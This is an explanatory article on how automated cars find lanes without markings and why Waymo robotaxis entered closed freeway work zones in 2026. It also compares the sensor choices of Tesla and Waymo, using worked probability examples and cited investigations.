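Cars with driver assistance also still hit other vehicles. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a car using partial automation hit a stopped vehicle. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, no performance standards exist for partial automation or driver-monitoring systems.

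### Road edges, posts and traffic

Without paint, a car can look for the edges of the road. A kerb appears in lidar data as a small step, and a camera can often distinguish asphalt from grass. The software measures the road's width and divides it into lanes, so a road 7 m wide probably has two lanes of 3.5 m. A road 9 m wide is harder to divide, because it could have three narrow lanes, or two lanes and a row of parked cars. Some researchers now label road edges along with the paint. *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) describes a collection of recordings whose labelled lines include many road edges and kerbstones.

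The car can also use other vehicles to find its lane. A row of parked cars marks the side of the usable road, and oncoming traffic shows which part to keep out of. The car can follow the path of the vehicle ahead, unless that vehicle is turning into a driveway.

Snow can cover both the paint and the kerb. In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) tested three lane detectors on simulated German country roads. The table gives the share of lane points that each detector placed within five pixels of the correct position.

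| Detector | Trained and tested in summer | Trained in summer, tested on full snow cover | Trained in winter, tested on full snow cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 92% | 4% | 75% |
| RESA | 92% | 4% | 74% |
| UFLD | 82% | 62% | 64% |

The lane detector UFLD did surprisingly well without winter training. The researchers explain that the roads always had two lanes of the same width, so the network could learn that layout in summer and predict it under snow. On a road with three lanes, it would confidently predict the wrong layout. Winter training helped the other two detectors a great deal, but all the images came from a simulator, and real snow is more varied.

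The researchers also tried to find the lane from the posts beside the road. On these roads the posts stand half a metre outside the lane edge, and each lane is 3.5 m wide. If the posts on opposite sides are a distance D apart and each lane has width w, both in metres, the number of lanes is

n = (D − 1) / w

Posts 8 m apart therefore mean two lanes. The software draws a smooth curve from each post to the next on the same side:

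B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t·P₁ + 3(1 − t)t²·P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are the positions of the two posts, and t runs from 0 at the first to 1 at the second. P₁ and P₂ set the curve's direction as it leaves the first post and reaches the second, so that successive pieces join without a kink. Moving the curve half a metre inwards gives the edge of the lane, and moving it another 3.5 m gives the centre line.

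After winter training, the best versions of this method scored 74% for three-dimensional accuracy on fully covered roads, compared with at most 29% for the ordinary lane detectors. Two camera-based detectors trained to find white posts against green fields found none against snow. The best lidar detector needed no winter training because it doesn't rely on colour.

The posts are about 30 m apart, and a car often detects only the next one. The researchers found they could extend the curve by 10 m before the errors became large. If that gives a car 40 m of known lane, and it can brake at 2 m/s² on packed snow, it would have to be travelling at about 26 mph or less to stop within that distance.

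Drivers in snow tend to follow other vehicles' tyre tracks, which may not match the painted lanes underneath. A car that kept to the buried lane could end up too close to the traffic beside it. Waymo writes in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and also takes into account what other road users do. The company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow by then, but it gives no figures for how well its cars keep their lanes. In *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026), experts say the problems of snow can be overcome with more training data and time.

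### Reading the lane from a map

A high-definition map stores the position of lanes, kerbs and road edges to within centimetres. To use it, the car first gets a rough position from satellite signals, which can be several metres out. It then compares its lidar or camera data with the kerbs, walls and poles on the map, and tries small shifts and rotations until the two match. The match gives the car's position on the map, which shows the lane even where the road has no paint.

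Small errors in matching the car's surroundings to the map still matter. If the software has the car's heading wrong by half a degree, it misplaces the lane 50 m ahead by 44 cm. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 75 cm to spare on each side. Banks of ploughed snow can spoil the match by hiding kerbs and adding walls that aren't on the map. On a long, straight road between fields, the software may identify the car's lane but not its distance from the next exit.

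### Predicting the layout

A neural network can also draw a map as the car drives. It combines images from all the cameras into a view from above and outputs lines for road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Because it learns from stored maps, it can sometimes predict a lane where there is no paint.

Early tests made these networks look better than they were. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) found an 85% overlap between the training and test locations in the usual version of nuScenes. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) retrained several networks using separate training and test locations. Their average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, dropped by more than 35 points on nuScenes and by 12 on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives.

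The networks had partly memorised the places where they were trained. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), some drew roads that no camera could see. Two of these networks used only the current images, so they must have learned those roads in training rather than from images taken a moment earlier. In effect, such a network contains a hidden map, which can go out of date like any other but is much harder to inspect or correct.

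Researchers now often use separate locations for training and testing. *MapLightning* (2026) does so by default, and reduces the overlap to 0.9% on nuScenes and zero on Argoverse 2. Its tests cover an area 60 m long and 30 m wide around the car, so they extend only about 30 m ahead. On a dry road, a car can stop within that distance from about 39 mph, but not from highway speed.

### Mapped or mapless

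When the lane markings are gone but the road hasn't changed, a stored map is a better guide than the car's sensors. It also shows the lane beyond a bend or behind a truck, where the sensors can't detect it. *D2HDMap* (2026) notes that mapping from sensors alone is unreliable at long range and when something blocks the view, but that an out-of-date stored map can make driving less safe.

Combining the map with the cameras takes more than an average, because the map can be out of date. Suppose the map is usually right to within 10 cm and the cameras to within 30 cm. The standard method weights each by one over the square of its error, which gives the map 90% of the weight. This works well until a road crew moves the lane by a metre. The combined estimate is then 10 cm from the old lane and 90 cm from the new one, so the car drives over the line.

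A large disagreement between the map and the cameras is a useful warning. With those errors, the two would typically differ by about 32 cm, so a difference of a metre suggests that something has changed. The car should then stop averaging them, slow down and work out which one to trust. If the new paint is clear, it should probably trust the cameras. But the cameras may instead have picked up an old line or a tar seam, in which case the map is right. If there are traffic cones, they can override both the map and the lines the cameras detect.

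A map can also be wrong from the start, as with the missing road edge in Waymo's utility pole recall. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people making these maps by hand, marking the road to within centimetres and then checking the result. It adds that reliably detecting every later change is still unsolved.

The United States has about 4 million miles of public road. If 100 survey cars each covered 100 miles a day, they would take more than a year to cover it all once, and labelling and updating the data would take more time. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to sell cars that drive themselves anywhere, but less so for a robotaxi company, whose cars drive the same streets every day and can measure them again as they go.

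Waymo still starts in a new city by mapping it. In Germany, the company would map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo is growing quickly even so. It was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The announcement doesn't show how long the preparation took or what it cost.

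Software that needs no detailed map is much cheaper to extend, because a car can try a new road immediately. But without a map, the car's estimate of its lane is less certain where markings are missing. That may be acceptable for a driver-assistance system if the driver is paying attention. A robotaxi has nobody to correct it, so the cost of a map is easier to justify.

Some researchers are trying to get most of the benefit from a cheaper map. D2HDMap gives the network only the lines along which vehicles normally drive. *SatMap* (2026) uses satellite images, which can show parts of the road hidden from the car's cameras, though trees may cover the road and the images may predate the latest roadworks. *Driver2Map* (2026) combines satellite images with an ordinary street map, but someone has to match landmarks by hand for each city. The paper describes methods that build maps as the car drives,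 including its own, as still laboratory prototypes.

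## Why do driverless cars enter lanes closed by cones and signs?

When a road crew closes a lane for the night, a car has to follow the cones and signs instead of its stored map and the painted lines. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes and work zones at least 24 times.

### Gaps wider than a car

A cone is easier to detect than most debris. At 100 m, about four lidar rows 0.1 degrees apart hit a cone 70 cm tall, and the cone is about 16 pixels tall in the example camera's image. But a single cone is weak evidence that a lane is closed, because it may mark a pothole or have fallen off a truck. A closed lane usually has a row of cones, with gaps making up most of the row's length.

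On a 65 mph freeway in the United States, crews typically place cones about 20 m apart where a closure begins and up to 40 m apart alongside the closed lane. A car can change lanes through a 40 m gap without slowing down. If it moves 3.7 m sideways with a gentle acceleration of 1.5 m/s², its body is across the line of cones for about a second, during which it travels 29 m. Adding 5 m for the car's length gives a required gap of about 34 m. A planner that only has to avoid touching objects would accept this path.

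The direction of the row is also hard to measure. At the start of a closure, the cones run diagonally across the lane to guide traffic out of it. At 65 mph this diagonal is usually about 240 m long, so each cone stands only 30 cm farther across the lane than the one before. If the software's error in placing each cone is also about 30 cm, two neighbouring cones aren't enough to determine whether the row crosses the lane or runs beside it. The software needs four or five cones, spread over 60 to 80 m.

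Even if a car locates every cone in a row perfectly, it can't tell from the cones alone which side is closed. It needs other clues, such as a sign, a flashing arrow, parked work vehicles or the route other drivers take.

### The incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's first work-zone recall, 26E035, covers 3,871 vehicles that use its fifth-generation system and can drive on freeways without a human driver. In the filing, Waymo describes six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Each time, a car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a freeway work zone.

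Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out. Without that information, a car's map shows an ordinary open ramp, and the car has to recognise a temporary sign to detect the closure. On 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of and responded to closures.

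On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple in San Francisco whose car sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

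Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed the May incidents to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

### How avoiding one hazard led to another

Waymo has not identified the other hazards or published how its planner ranks them. But a simple example shows how a planner could choose a closed lane if it weights harm by its probability, as in the earlier rule for when to brake.

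Suppose a truck begins to drift towards the car near a merge. Staying in the lane carries an expected penalty of 10. Moving into the next lane carries a penalty of 100 if that lane is closed and none if it is open. The planner should then change lanes only if the next lane is less than 10% likely to be closed.

Before the car detects any cones, the odds that the next lane is closed might be 1 to 1,000. Suppose a cone is 100 times as likely to appear beside a closed lane as beside an open one. After detecting one cone, the software calculates odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%, so the car moves over and passes between the cones. If a second cone in line with the first raises the odds tenfold, the probability of a closure rises to 50%, and the car stays in its lane. If the software recognises that cone even a moment too late, the car enters the closed lane.

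The planner can also choose wrongly when it has recognised the closure. If engineers had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 8 instead of 100, the car would move over even if it put the probability of a closure at 100%. These two errors correspond to the two causes in Waymo's filing, and they can combine.

Such a planner is especially likely to choose a closed lane because the lane is often empty. The truck is a few metres away, and the car's sensors measure it directly. The workers may be out of sight 300 m farther on, about ten seconds away at 65 mph. Unless the software treats the cones as evidence of people and machinery ahead, it rates the closed lane as the safest place on a busy freeway.

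Engineers can't simply forbid the car to cross a row of cones, because an empty closed lane may be the best way to escape a truck that is about to crush it. A very high penalty for crossing cones would also make the car react strongly to a few stray ones, perhaps by braking hard in fast traffic.

### The June update

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the company's report is dated 12 June. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

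The new software was better at recognising freeway work zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in those zones, and slowed the car when it detected a possible work zone. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph roughly halves the stopping distance, which is useful even when the software is unsure. But it puts a slow car close to fast traffic if the lane turns out to be open.

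Waymo also changed how it operates the fleet. It improved how it identifies planned work zones, and it gave cars that enter a freeway work zone more access to Remote Assistance, in which staff help a car from a distance.

### New incursions in the autumn

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the second recall filing, which Wilkins quotes. On 6 November the company updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

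Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones, according to recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. They are almost certainly the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that incident to 5 November, which would be before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the later date.

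The June update did not solve the problem, but it may have made incursions rarer, because the known incidents resumed only in October, three months after the cars returned to the freeway. No one can calculate a failure rate until Waymo publishes how many freeway work zones its cars passed correctly.

The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. A traffic break closes the whole road without cones, and the road beyond the patrol car is clear, so a planner that treats the patrol car as just a slow vehicle will try to overtake it.

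### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety". He said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. The traffic break also contributed to the decision. Groveman said the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents in May.

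The DMV could have revoked Waymo's permit altogether, since an "imminent hazard" is one of the grounds for doing so, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. Instead it left Waymo free to carry passengers on ordinary streets. To return to the freeway, Waymo must prove that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

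Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on all US freeways. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed the second recall, 26E086. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which appear to be the whole driverless fleet. Waymo says that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company was still working on a remedy at the end of November and does not appear to have announced one by early December. Until it does, keeping the cars off freeways prevents the problem.

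### Waymo's reply

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that none of the closed-lane events in the second recall caused a collision or injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the 13 incidents behind the first recall also caused no collisions or injuries.

None of the 24 incursions ended in a collision, but 24 are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, all 24 would still end without one about one time in 20. Seven of them also took place on a single day, perhaps in very similar conditions, so they provide less evidence than seven on separate days would. Waymo also cites its overall crash record, but that covers all its driving and can't show how the cars behave around road workers.

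A car at freeway speed could severely harm workers on foot, who have little protection. Work-zone crashes killed 891 people and injured 37,701 in the United States in 2022, according to National Safety Council figures cited in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring, 2026). These figures cover all traffic, so they don't measure the risk from robotaxis, but they are one reason a regulator might act before the first injury.

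### Research on detecting roadworks

Wullrich and colleagues built a system that detects individual cones, barriers and vertical panels (the upright striped boards common at German roadworks) and groups those that stand close together into a single site. A neural network finds the objects in camera images, and lidar supplies their positions. The software assigns two panels to the same site if they are no more than 12 m apart along the road, because German crews typically place them every 10 m. For two barriers, the limit is 2 m.

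General driving datasets contain few roadworks, so the researchers first trained the network on images from ROADWork, a collection of more than 7,000 images from US cities. They used about 4,200 of these, which they relabelled for German traffic. Cones made up 68% of the labelled objects. The researchers then trained the network on 2,000 images from their own test drives in Berlin.

Early versions reported too many objects that weren't there. The researchers checked about 100,000 frames by hand and found more than 3,200 that caused errors. They added these to the data as examples of scenes without roadworks, and raised the share of such images from 10% to over 60%. False alarms fell by more than 80%, and misses fell by a quarter.

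The network gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. When the minimum confidence was set close to 0, the network found about 90% of the objects on average, but up to 6% of detections in some categories were false. The researchers worried that a car might brake for these false detections, so they raised the minimum to 0.75 for barriers and 0.7 for everything else. The table shows the results at those settings.

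| Object | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 99% | 76% |
| Traffic cone | 100% | 95% |
| Panel telling drivers to pass on the left | 99% | 75% |
| Panel telling drivers to pass on the right | 99% | 88% |

The high threshold removed nearly all the false alarms, but the network missed about a quarter of the barriers and left-hand panels. Most of the missed objects were far away, and the car would probably detect them as it got closer. The software also combines several frames. In the final test, it found all the relevant objects at the eleven Berlin sites.

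Recall understates the harm of missing a panel, because a planner could treat the gap as a way through. If panels stand 10 m apart and the software misses one, it finds a 20 m gap. That exceeds its 12 m limit, so it may split one site into two until it has detected the missing panel often enough.

The result for cones is the weakest evidence in the table, since the test set contained only ten, as German crews rarely use cones for roadworks. The researchers trained and tested six versions of the network on different splits of the data. Five found all ten cones, and the other missed three behind a mesh fence. The lidar was a bigger problem than the camera. Its resolution was so low that it picked up cones only when they were very close to the car, so the software could not locate them any earlier.

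High speed leaves fewer chances to confirm a detection. The system tracks objects only within 50 m, which a car at 65 mph covers in 1.7 s. The software requires five detections before it accepts an object at 50 km/h (31 mph) but only two at 100 km/h (62 mph), which makes a false alarm more likely at the higher speed.

The system would need large changes to work on a US freeway. With cones 40 m apart, it could track at most two on one side of the lane at once, and its grouping rule would not connect them. Its positions were off by an average of 32 cm, which is accurate enough for steering around a barrier but about as large as the sideways step between neighbouring cones at the start of a freeway closure. Its range is still longer than that of a 2021 camera and lidar system, which Wullrich and colleagues put at 27 m. On a dry road, a car can stop within 27 m only if it is travelling at about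 36 mph or less.

### What detecting cones leaves unsolved

After finding the cones, a car still has to work out where the temporary lane runs. Wullrich and colleagues' system sometimes grouped panels on opposite sides of a curved road into one site, which would make the open lane between them appear blocked. It also could not measure a whole site as the car approached, because nearer objects hid farther ones. A car may therefore have to enter a temporary lane before it can tell where the lane ends.

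Advance notice of roadworks would help, but official records can be wrong. Of the eleven sites in Berlin, nine appeared on the city's public map, and none of those entries matched what the researchers measured. Some were about half a block away from the real site, and others did not show that a whole lane was closed. In one case, the researchers' system detected roadworks in November 2024 that the map did not show until late April 2025. If a company relies on such records to avoid planned closures, its cars will still meet some without warning. Some earlier research therefore treated published roadworks as uncertain evidence and combined them with the cones and signs the car itself detected.

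Other vehicles are a less reliable guide in a work zone than on an ordinary road. A dump truck that turns through a gap in the cones may be entering the work site, and a robotaxi that follows it will end up in the closed lane.

The software also has to keep track of instructions that the car can no longer detect. On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another over police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, this second recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the software update for that recall on 6 November. A closed ramp poses a similar problem because the car may be well past the sign when it reaches the first cones. If the software has not stored the sign's information, it has to recognise the closure again from the cones alone.

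If one car enters a closed lane, the company can block that stretch for the rest of the fleet within minutes. But a car that hasn't recognised the closure can't report it, so the warning has to come from a passenger, the police or the staff who monitor the cars.

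## Would more or different sensors solve the problem?

More accurate sensors would help a car locate traffic cones, but the car would still have to work out which side of them is closed. Better sensors should help more when a car fails to detect an obstacle at all. Tesla and Waymo disagree about which sensors a car needs to detect obstacles. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar.

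### Combining two sensors

Suppose a car has two sensors, and each misses 1% of real hazards and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless look-alikes. If their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor reports a hazard misses only 0.01% of hazards (1% of 1%), but it brakes for about 2% of look-alikes because either sensor can raise a false alarm. If it brakes only when both sensors report a hazard, it brakes for just 0.01% of look-alikes but misses about 2% of hazards.

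| When the car brakes | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, when it reports a hazard | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, when either reports a hazard | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two sensors, only when both do | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, when at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

In the earlier example, a car met one real hazard and 1,000 look-alikes every 1,000 miles. If it braked when either sensor reported a hazard, it would brake needlessly 20 times over that distance. If it waited for both, it would brake needlessly once every 10,000 miles, but it would miss one hazard in 50. With a third sensor, the car can brake when at least two of the three report a hazard, which greatly reduces both kinds of error.

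### When sensors fail together

Sensors' errors are rarely independent, because heavy rain, for example, can impair several sensors at once. Suppose 5% of hazards appear in heavy rain, and each of two sensors misses 15% of those. In dry weather each misses about 0.26%, so its overall miss rate is still 1%. If their errors are independent within each type of weather, both sensors miss 2.25% of hazards in heavy rain and about 0.11% of all hazards. This is 11 times the 0.01% that both would miss if their errors were independent overall.

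In general, if each sensor has a miss rate p, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the sensors always miss the same hazards. In the rain example it is only about 0.1, so the second sensor still cuts misses by almost nine-tenths, from 1% to 0.11%, though independent errors would have cut them to 0.01%.

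Designers therefore look for sensors that fail for different reasons. Glare that hides a truck from one camera will probably hide it from another beside it, but glare doesn't affect radar. Some causes of failure affect every sensor, though. A parked van can hide a child from all of them, and neural networks trained on the same recordings may miss the same unfamiliar object.

### Why radar ignores parked cars

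Radar can complement a camera because it works well in fog and measures speed directly, but conventional car radars are poor at detecting stopped vehicles. To a car travelling at 65 mph, everything stationary ahead approaches at 65 mph, so speed doesn't distinguish a parked car from a road sign or a bridge. A vehicle moving ahead at 55 mph stands out because it approaches at only 10 mph.

The radar could separate a parked car from a roadside sign if it measured direction accurately. But if it can distinguish only objects at least 4 degrees apart, two objects 100 m away must be 7 m apart, or nearly two lane widths, for the radar to separate them. Many older radars can't measure height, so a bridge may look like a truck stopped beneath it. Measuring speed doesn't help either, because a sign 100 m ahead and one lane to the side approaches only 2 cm per second more slowly than an object straight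 ahead.

A car that braked for all these echoes would brake for bridges and overhead signs. Engineers therefore often made the software discard echoes from objects it had never detected moving, unless a camera confirmed them. The software can keep tracking a car that slows to a stop, because it has already detected that car moving. The dangerous case is a vehicle that is already stationary when the radar first detects it, perhaps after the car in front changes lanes.

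A vehicle crossing the road can also look stationary to radar, which measures only motion towards or away from itself. In two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a white trailer that was crossing a highway. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, blames the vision software, which did not detect the white trailer against a bright sky. Both cars still had radar, which Tesla later removed, but this second kind of sensor did not prevent the crashes.

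### Teslas and stopped emergency vehicles

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked on a freeway in Culver City, California. The NTSB found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working.

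By June 2022, NHTSA was examining 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death, according to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Where there was video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 65 mph covers about 230 m in that time, three times the distance it needs to stop. Most of the cars gave a collision warning immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half of the crashes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. In the 11 crashes with enough data, every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash.

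Eleven of the 16 crashes happened before May 2021, when Tesla began delivering cars without radar, so those 11 cars had radar. The practice of discarding echoes from stationary objects may explain why it didn't help more, but NHTSA doesn't mention radar in its findings. The cars' cameras didn't prevent the crashes either.

NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

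NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, blames the crashes on a "weak driver engagement system" that did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to improve driver warnings. NHTSA found the same pattern of crashes in all Tesla models and hardware versions, so the pattern seems to have occurred both with and without radar. But the agency gives no crash rates by version, so one version could still be considerably safer than another.

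### What imaging radar changes

An imaging radar measures direction much more finely than a conventional one, horizontally and vertically. The smallest angle a radar can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of its antenna array. With 4 mm waves, an array has to be about 23 cm wide to distinguish objects 1 degree apart. Engineers don't need to fill that width with antennas, because each pairing of a transmitter with a receiver acts like a separate antenna. A conventional radar with three transmitters and four receivers has 12 pairings, and an imaging radar with 12 transmitters and 16 receivers has 192.

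A radar with a resolution of 1 degree can separate objects 1.7 m apart at a distance of 100 m. That is enough to tell which lane a stopped truck is in and to distinguish the truck from a bridge 5 m above the road. The software can then keep stationary echoes it would otherwise discard, though this will also bring back some false alarms.

Imaging radar still can't show the shape of a box or a tyre at that distance, and wood and plastic return only weak echoes. It should help a lot with parked fire engines but much less with small debris.

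### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" at a company event in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, said the audience had driven there using their eyes and brains, not lasers. He added that road signs and traffic lights are meant for human vision, so a car has to understand images whatever other sensors it has.

Cameras are also much cheaper. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Tesla could therefore fit its system to every car it sold and collect far more data. By then it had more than a billion miles of data from cars equipped with Autopilot, compared with Waymo's 10 million. Lidar has become much cheaper since, which weakens the argument about cost.

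Without lidar or radar, Tesla relies on a neural network trained to estimate distance from clues such as the point where an object touches the road. On a flat road, the line from a camera 1.4 m high to the base of an object 75 m away slopes down at 1.07 degrees. If the software gets that angle wrong by 0.05 degrees, it may place the object nearly 4 m too far away. The car can allow for an error of that size by braking slightly earlier.

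Fortune (2021) reported that Tesla would stop using radar in Model 3 and Model Y cars delivered from May 2021. According to Electrek (2025), Musk overruled Tesla engineers who tried to persuade him to keep it. In August 2025 Musk said that Tesla had turned off its radars "to increase safety". According to Teslarati, he argued that extra sensors cause "sensor contention" and asked which sensor should take precedence when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras.

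### Which sensor wins?

The answer to Musk's question depends on how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Suppose the odds that an object is a real hazard are 1 to 1,000 before the sensors report anything. A sensor that misses 1% of real hazards and falsely reports 1% of look-alikes is 99 times as likely to report a real hazard as a look-alike, so a report multiplies the odds by 99, and the lack of one divides them by 99. If lidar reports a hazard and an equally reliable camera doesn't, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. If the threshold for braking is a probability of 1%, the car doesn't brake.

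If the camera faces a low sun and misses half of all hazards, its failure to report one only halves the odds of a hazard. With the lidar's report, those odds become about 50 to 1,000, a probability of nearly 5%, so the car brakes.

This method fails if the software doesn't detect that glare has impaired the camera, or if engineers have overestimated how reliable a sensor is. If a crude radar reports an obstacle for half of all bridges and signs, its report should only double the odds that an obstacle is there. Software that gave the report more weight would brake needlessly, and removing the radar might then make the car safer. So Tesla may have been right that its old radar did more harm than good in its system, but an imaging radar or a lidar wouldn't necessarily do the same.

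Removing a sensor also makes errors in the others harder to detect. If lidar and camera data conflict, the mismatch can prompt the software to slow down and check. With only the camera, the software may have no sign that anything is wrong. Removing the radar from Teslas did not immediately end phantom braking either, since NHTSA found that some of it coincided with the change.

### Waymo's case for lidar and radar

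Engineers were combining sensors before Waymo existed. In 2005 a Stanford University car called Stanley won a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It used five laser scanners, a camera and two radars. Miller writes that radar could still detect metal obstacles when dust blocked the camera and lasers. Sebastian Thrun, who oversaw Stanley, later led the Google project that became Waymo.

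Waymo has kept to this approach. At a Google conference in May 2025, it showed examples of its cars using all their sensors to avoid pedestrians, according to Contrary Research. Waymo chose these examples, so they don't show how often cameras alone would have failed. In August 2026, one of Waymo's two chief executives said that cameras alone can't support fully autonomous driving, according to TechRadar.

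Lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres, but its main advantage is that it can detect a solid object even if no neural network recognises it. Popular Science describes a Tesla on Full Self-Driving that did not brake before hitting a deer standing in the road. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggested that a small grey deer against grey pavement had given the camera too few features to detect. A lidar would very probably have recorded a cluster of points above the road.

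Mitra and William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thought a carmaker might one day achieve full autonomy with cameras alone, but said the approach did not yet match lidar's precision.

### What the evidence supports

The best test would be to drive the same car on the same roads with and without lidar, and count missed obstacles and needless braking. Neither Tesla nor Waymo appears to have published such a test. In the off-road study described earlier, a model marked out impassable ground much better with lidar than with cameras. This supports the case for lidar, but the study did not test emergency braking, and Tesla trains its networks on far more data than the study used.

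Tesla may have useful evidence. In its July 2026 letter about crashes in glare, fog and dust, NHTSA asked the company for any poor-visibility tests it ran before and after dropping radar. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many miles Teslas had driven in each mode each month since July 2024. The agency could use the answers to begin comparing the two systems.

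Tesla's robotaxi service provides some evidence against relying on cameras alone. In October 2026 Musk said that pets, which are hard to see in the dark, were limiting the service at night (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Darkness affects lidar much less than it affects cameras. Tesla may still solve the problem with better cameras and training, but another kind of sensor would probably help in this case.

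Musk claimed in 2025 that Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways" because of conflicts between sensors, but this claim has less support. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo later carried passengers on freeways in five areas. When it stopped these rides in November 2026, the reported problems were closed lanes and a police traffic break, and Waymo has not blamed conflicting sensors.

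However, extra sensors don't prevent every collision. Uber's car detected the woman it hit in Tempe with both radar and lidar. Waymo's cars carry all three kinds of sensor, but one hit a utility pole that it had detected, and another drove into floodwater that it had identified as possibly impassable. Better measurements might have helped the software judge the depth of the water, but the pole was already easy to detect.

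Sometimes a car has no sensor in the right place. In San Francisco in 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. Riggs told Popular Science that Cruise's engineers had not thought to put a camera underneath the car. A sensor there might have detected her, but the software would also have needed a rule for what to do next.

### An independent check

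A second sensor is more useful if it doesn't depend on the software that may have made a mistake. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate program that brakes when the main driving software has missed a solid obstacle. The program uses lidar and simple geometry, with no neural network.

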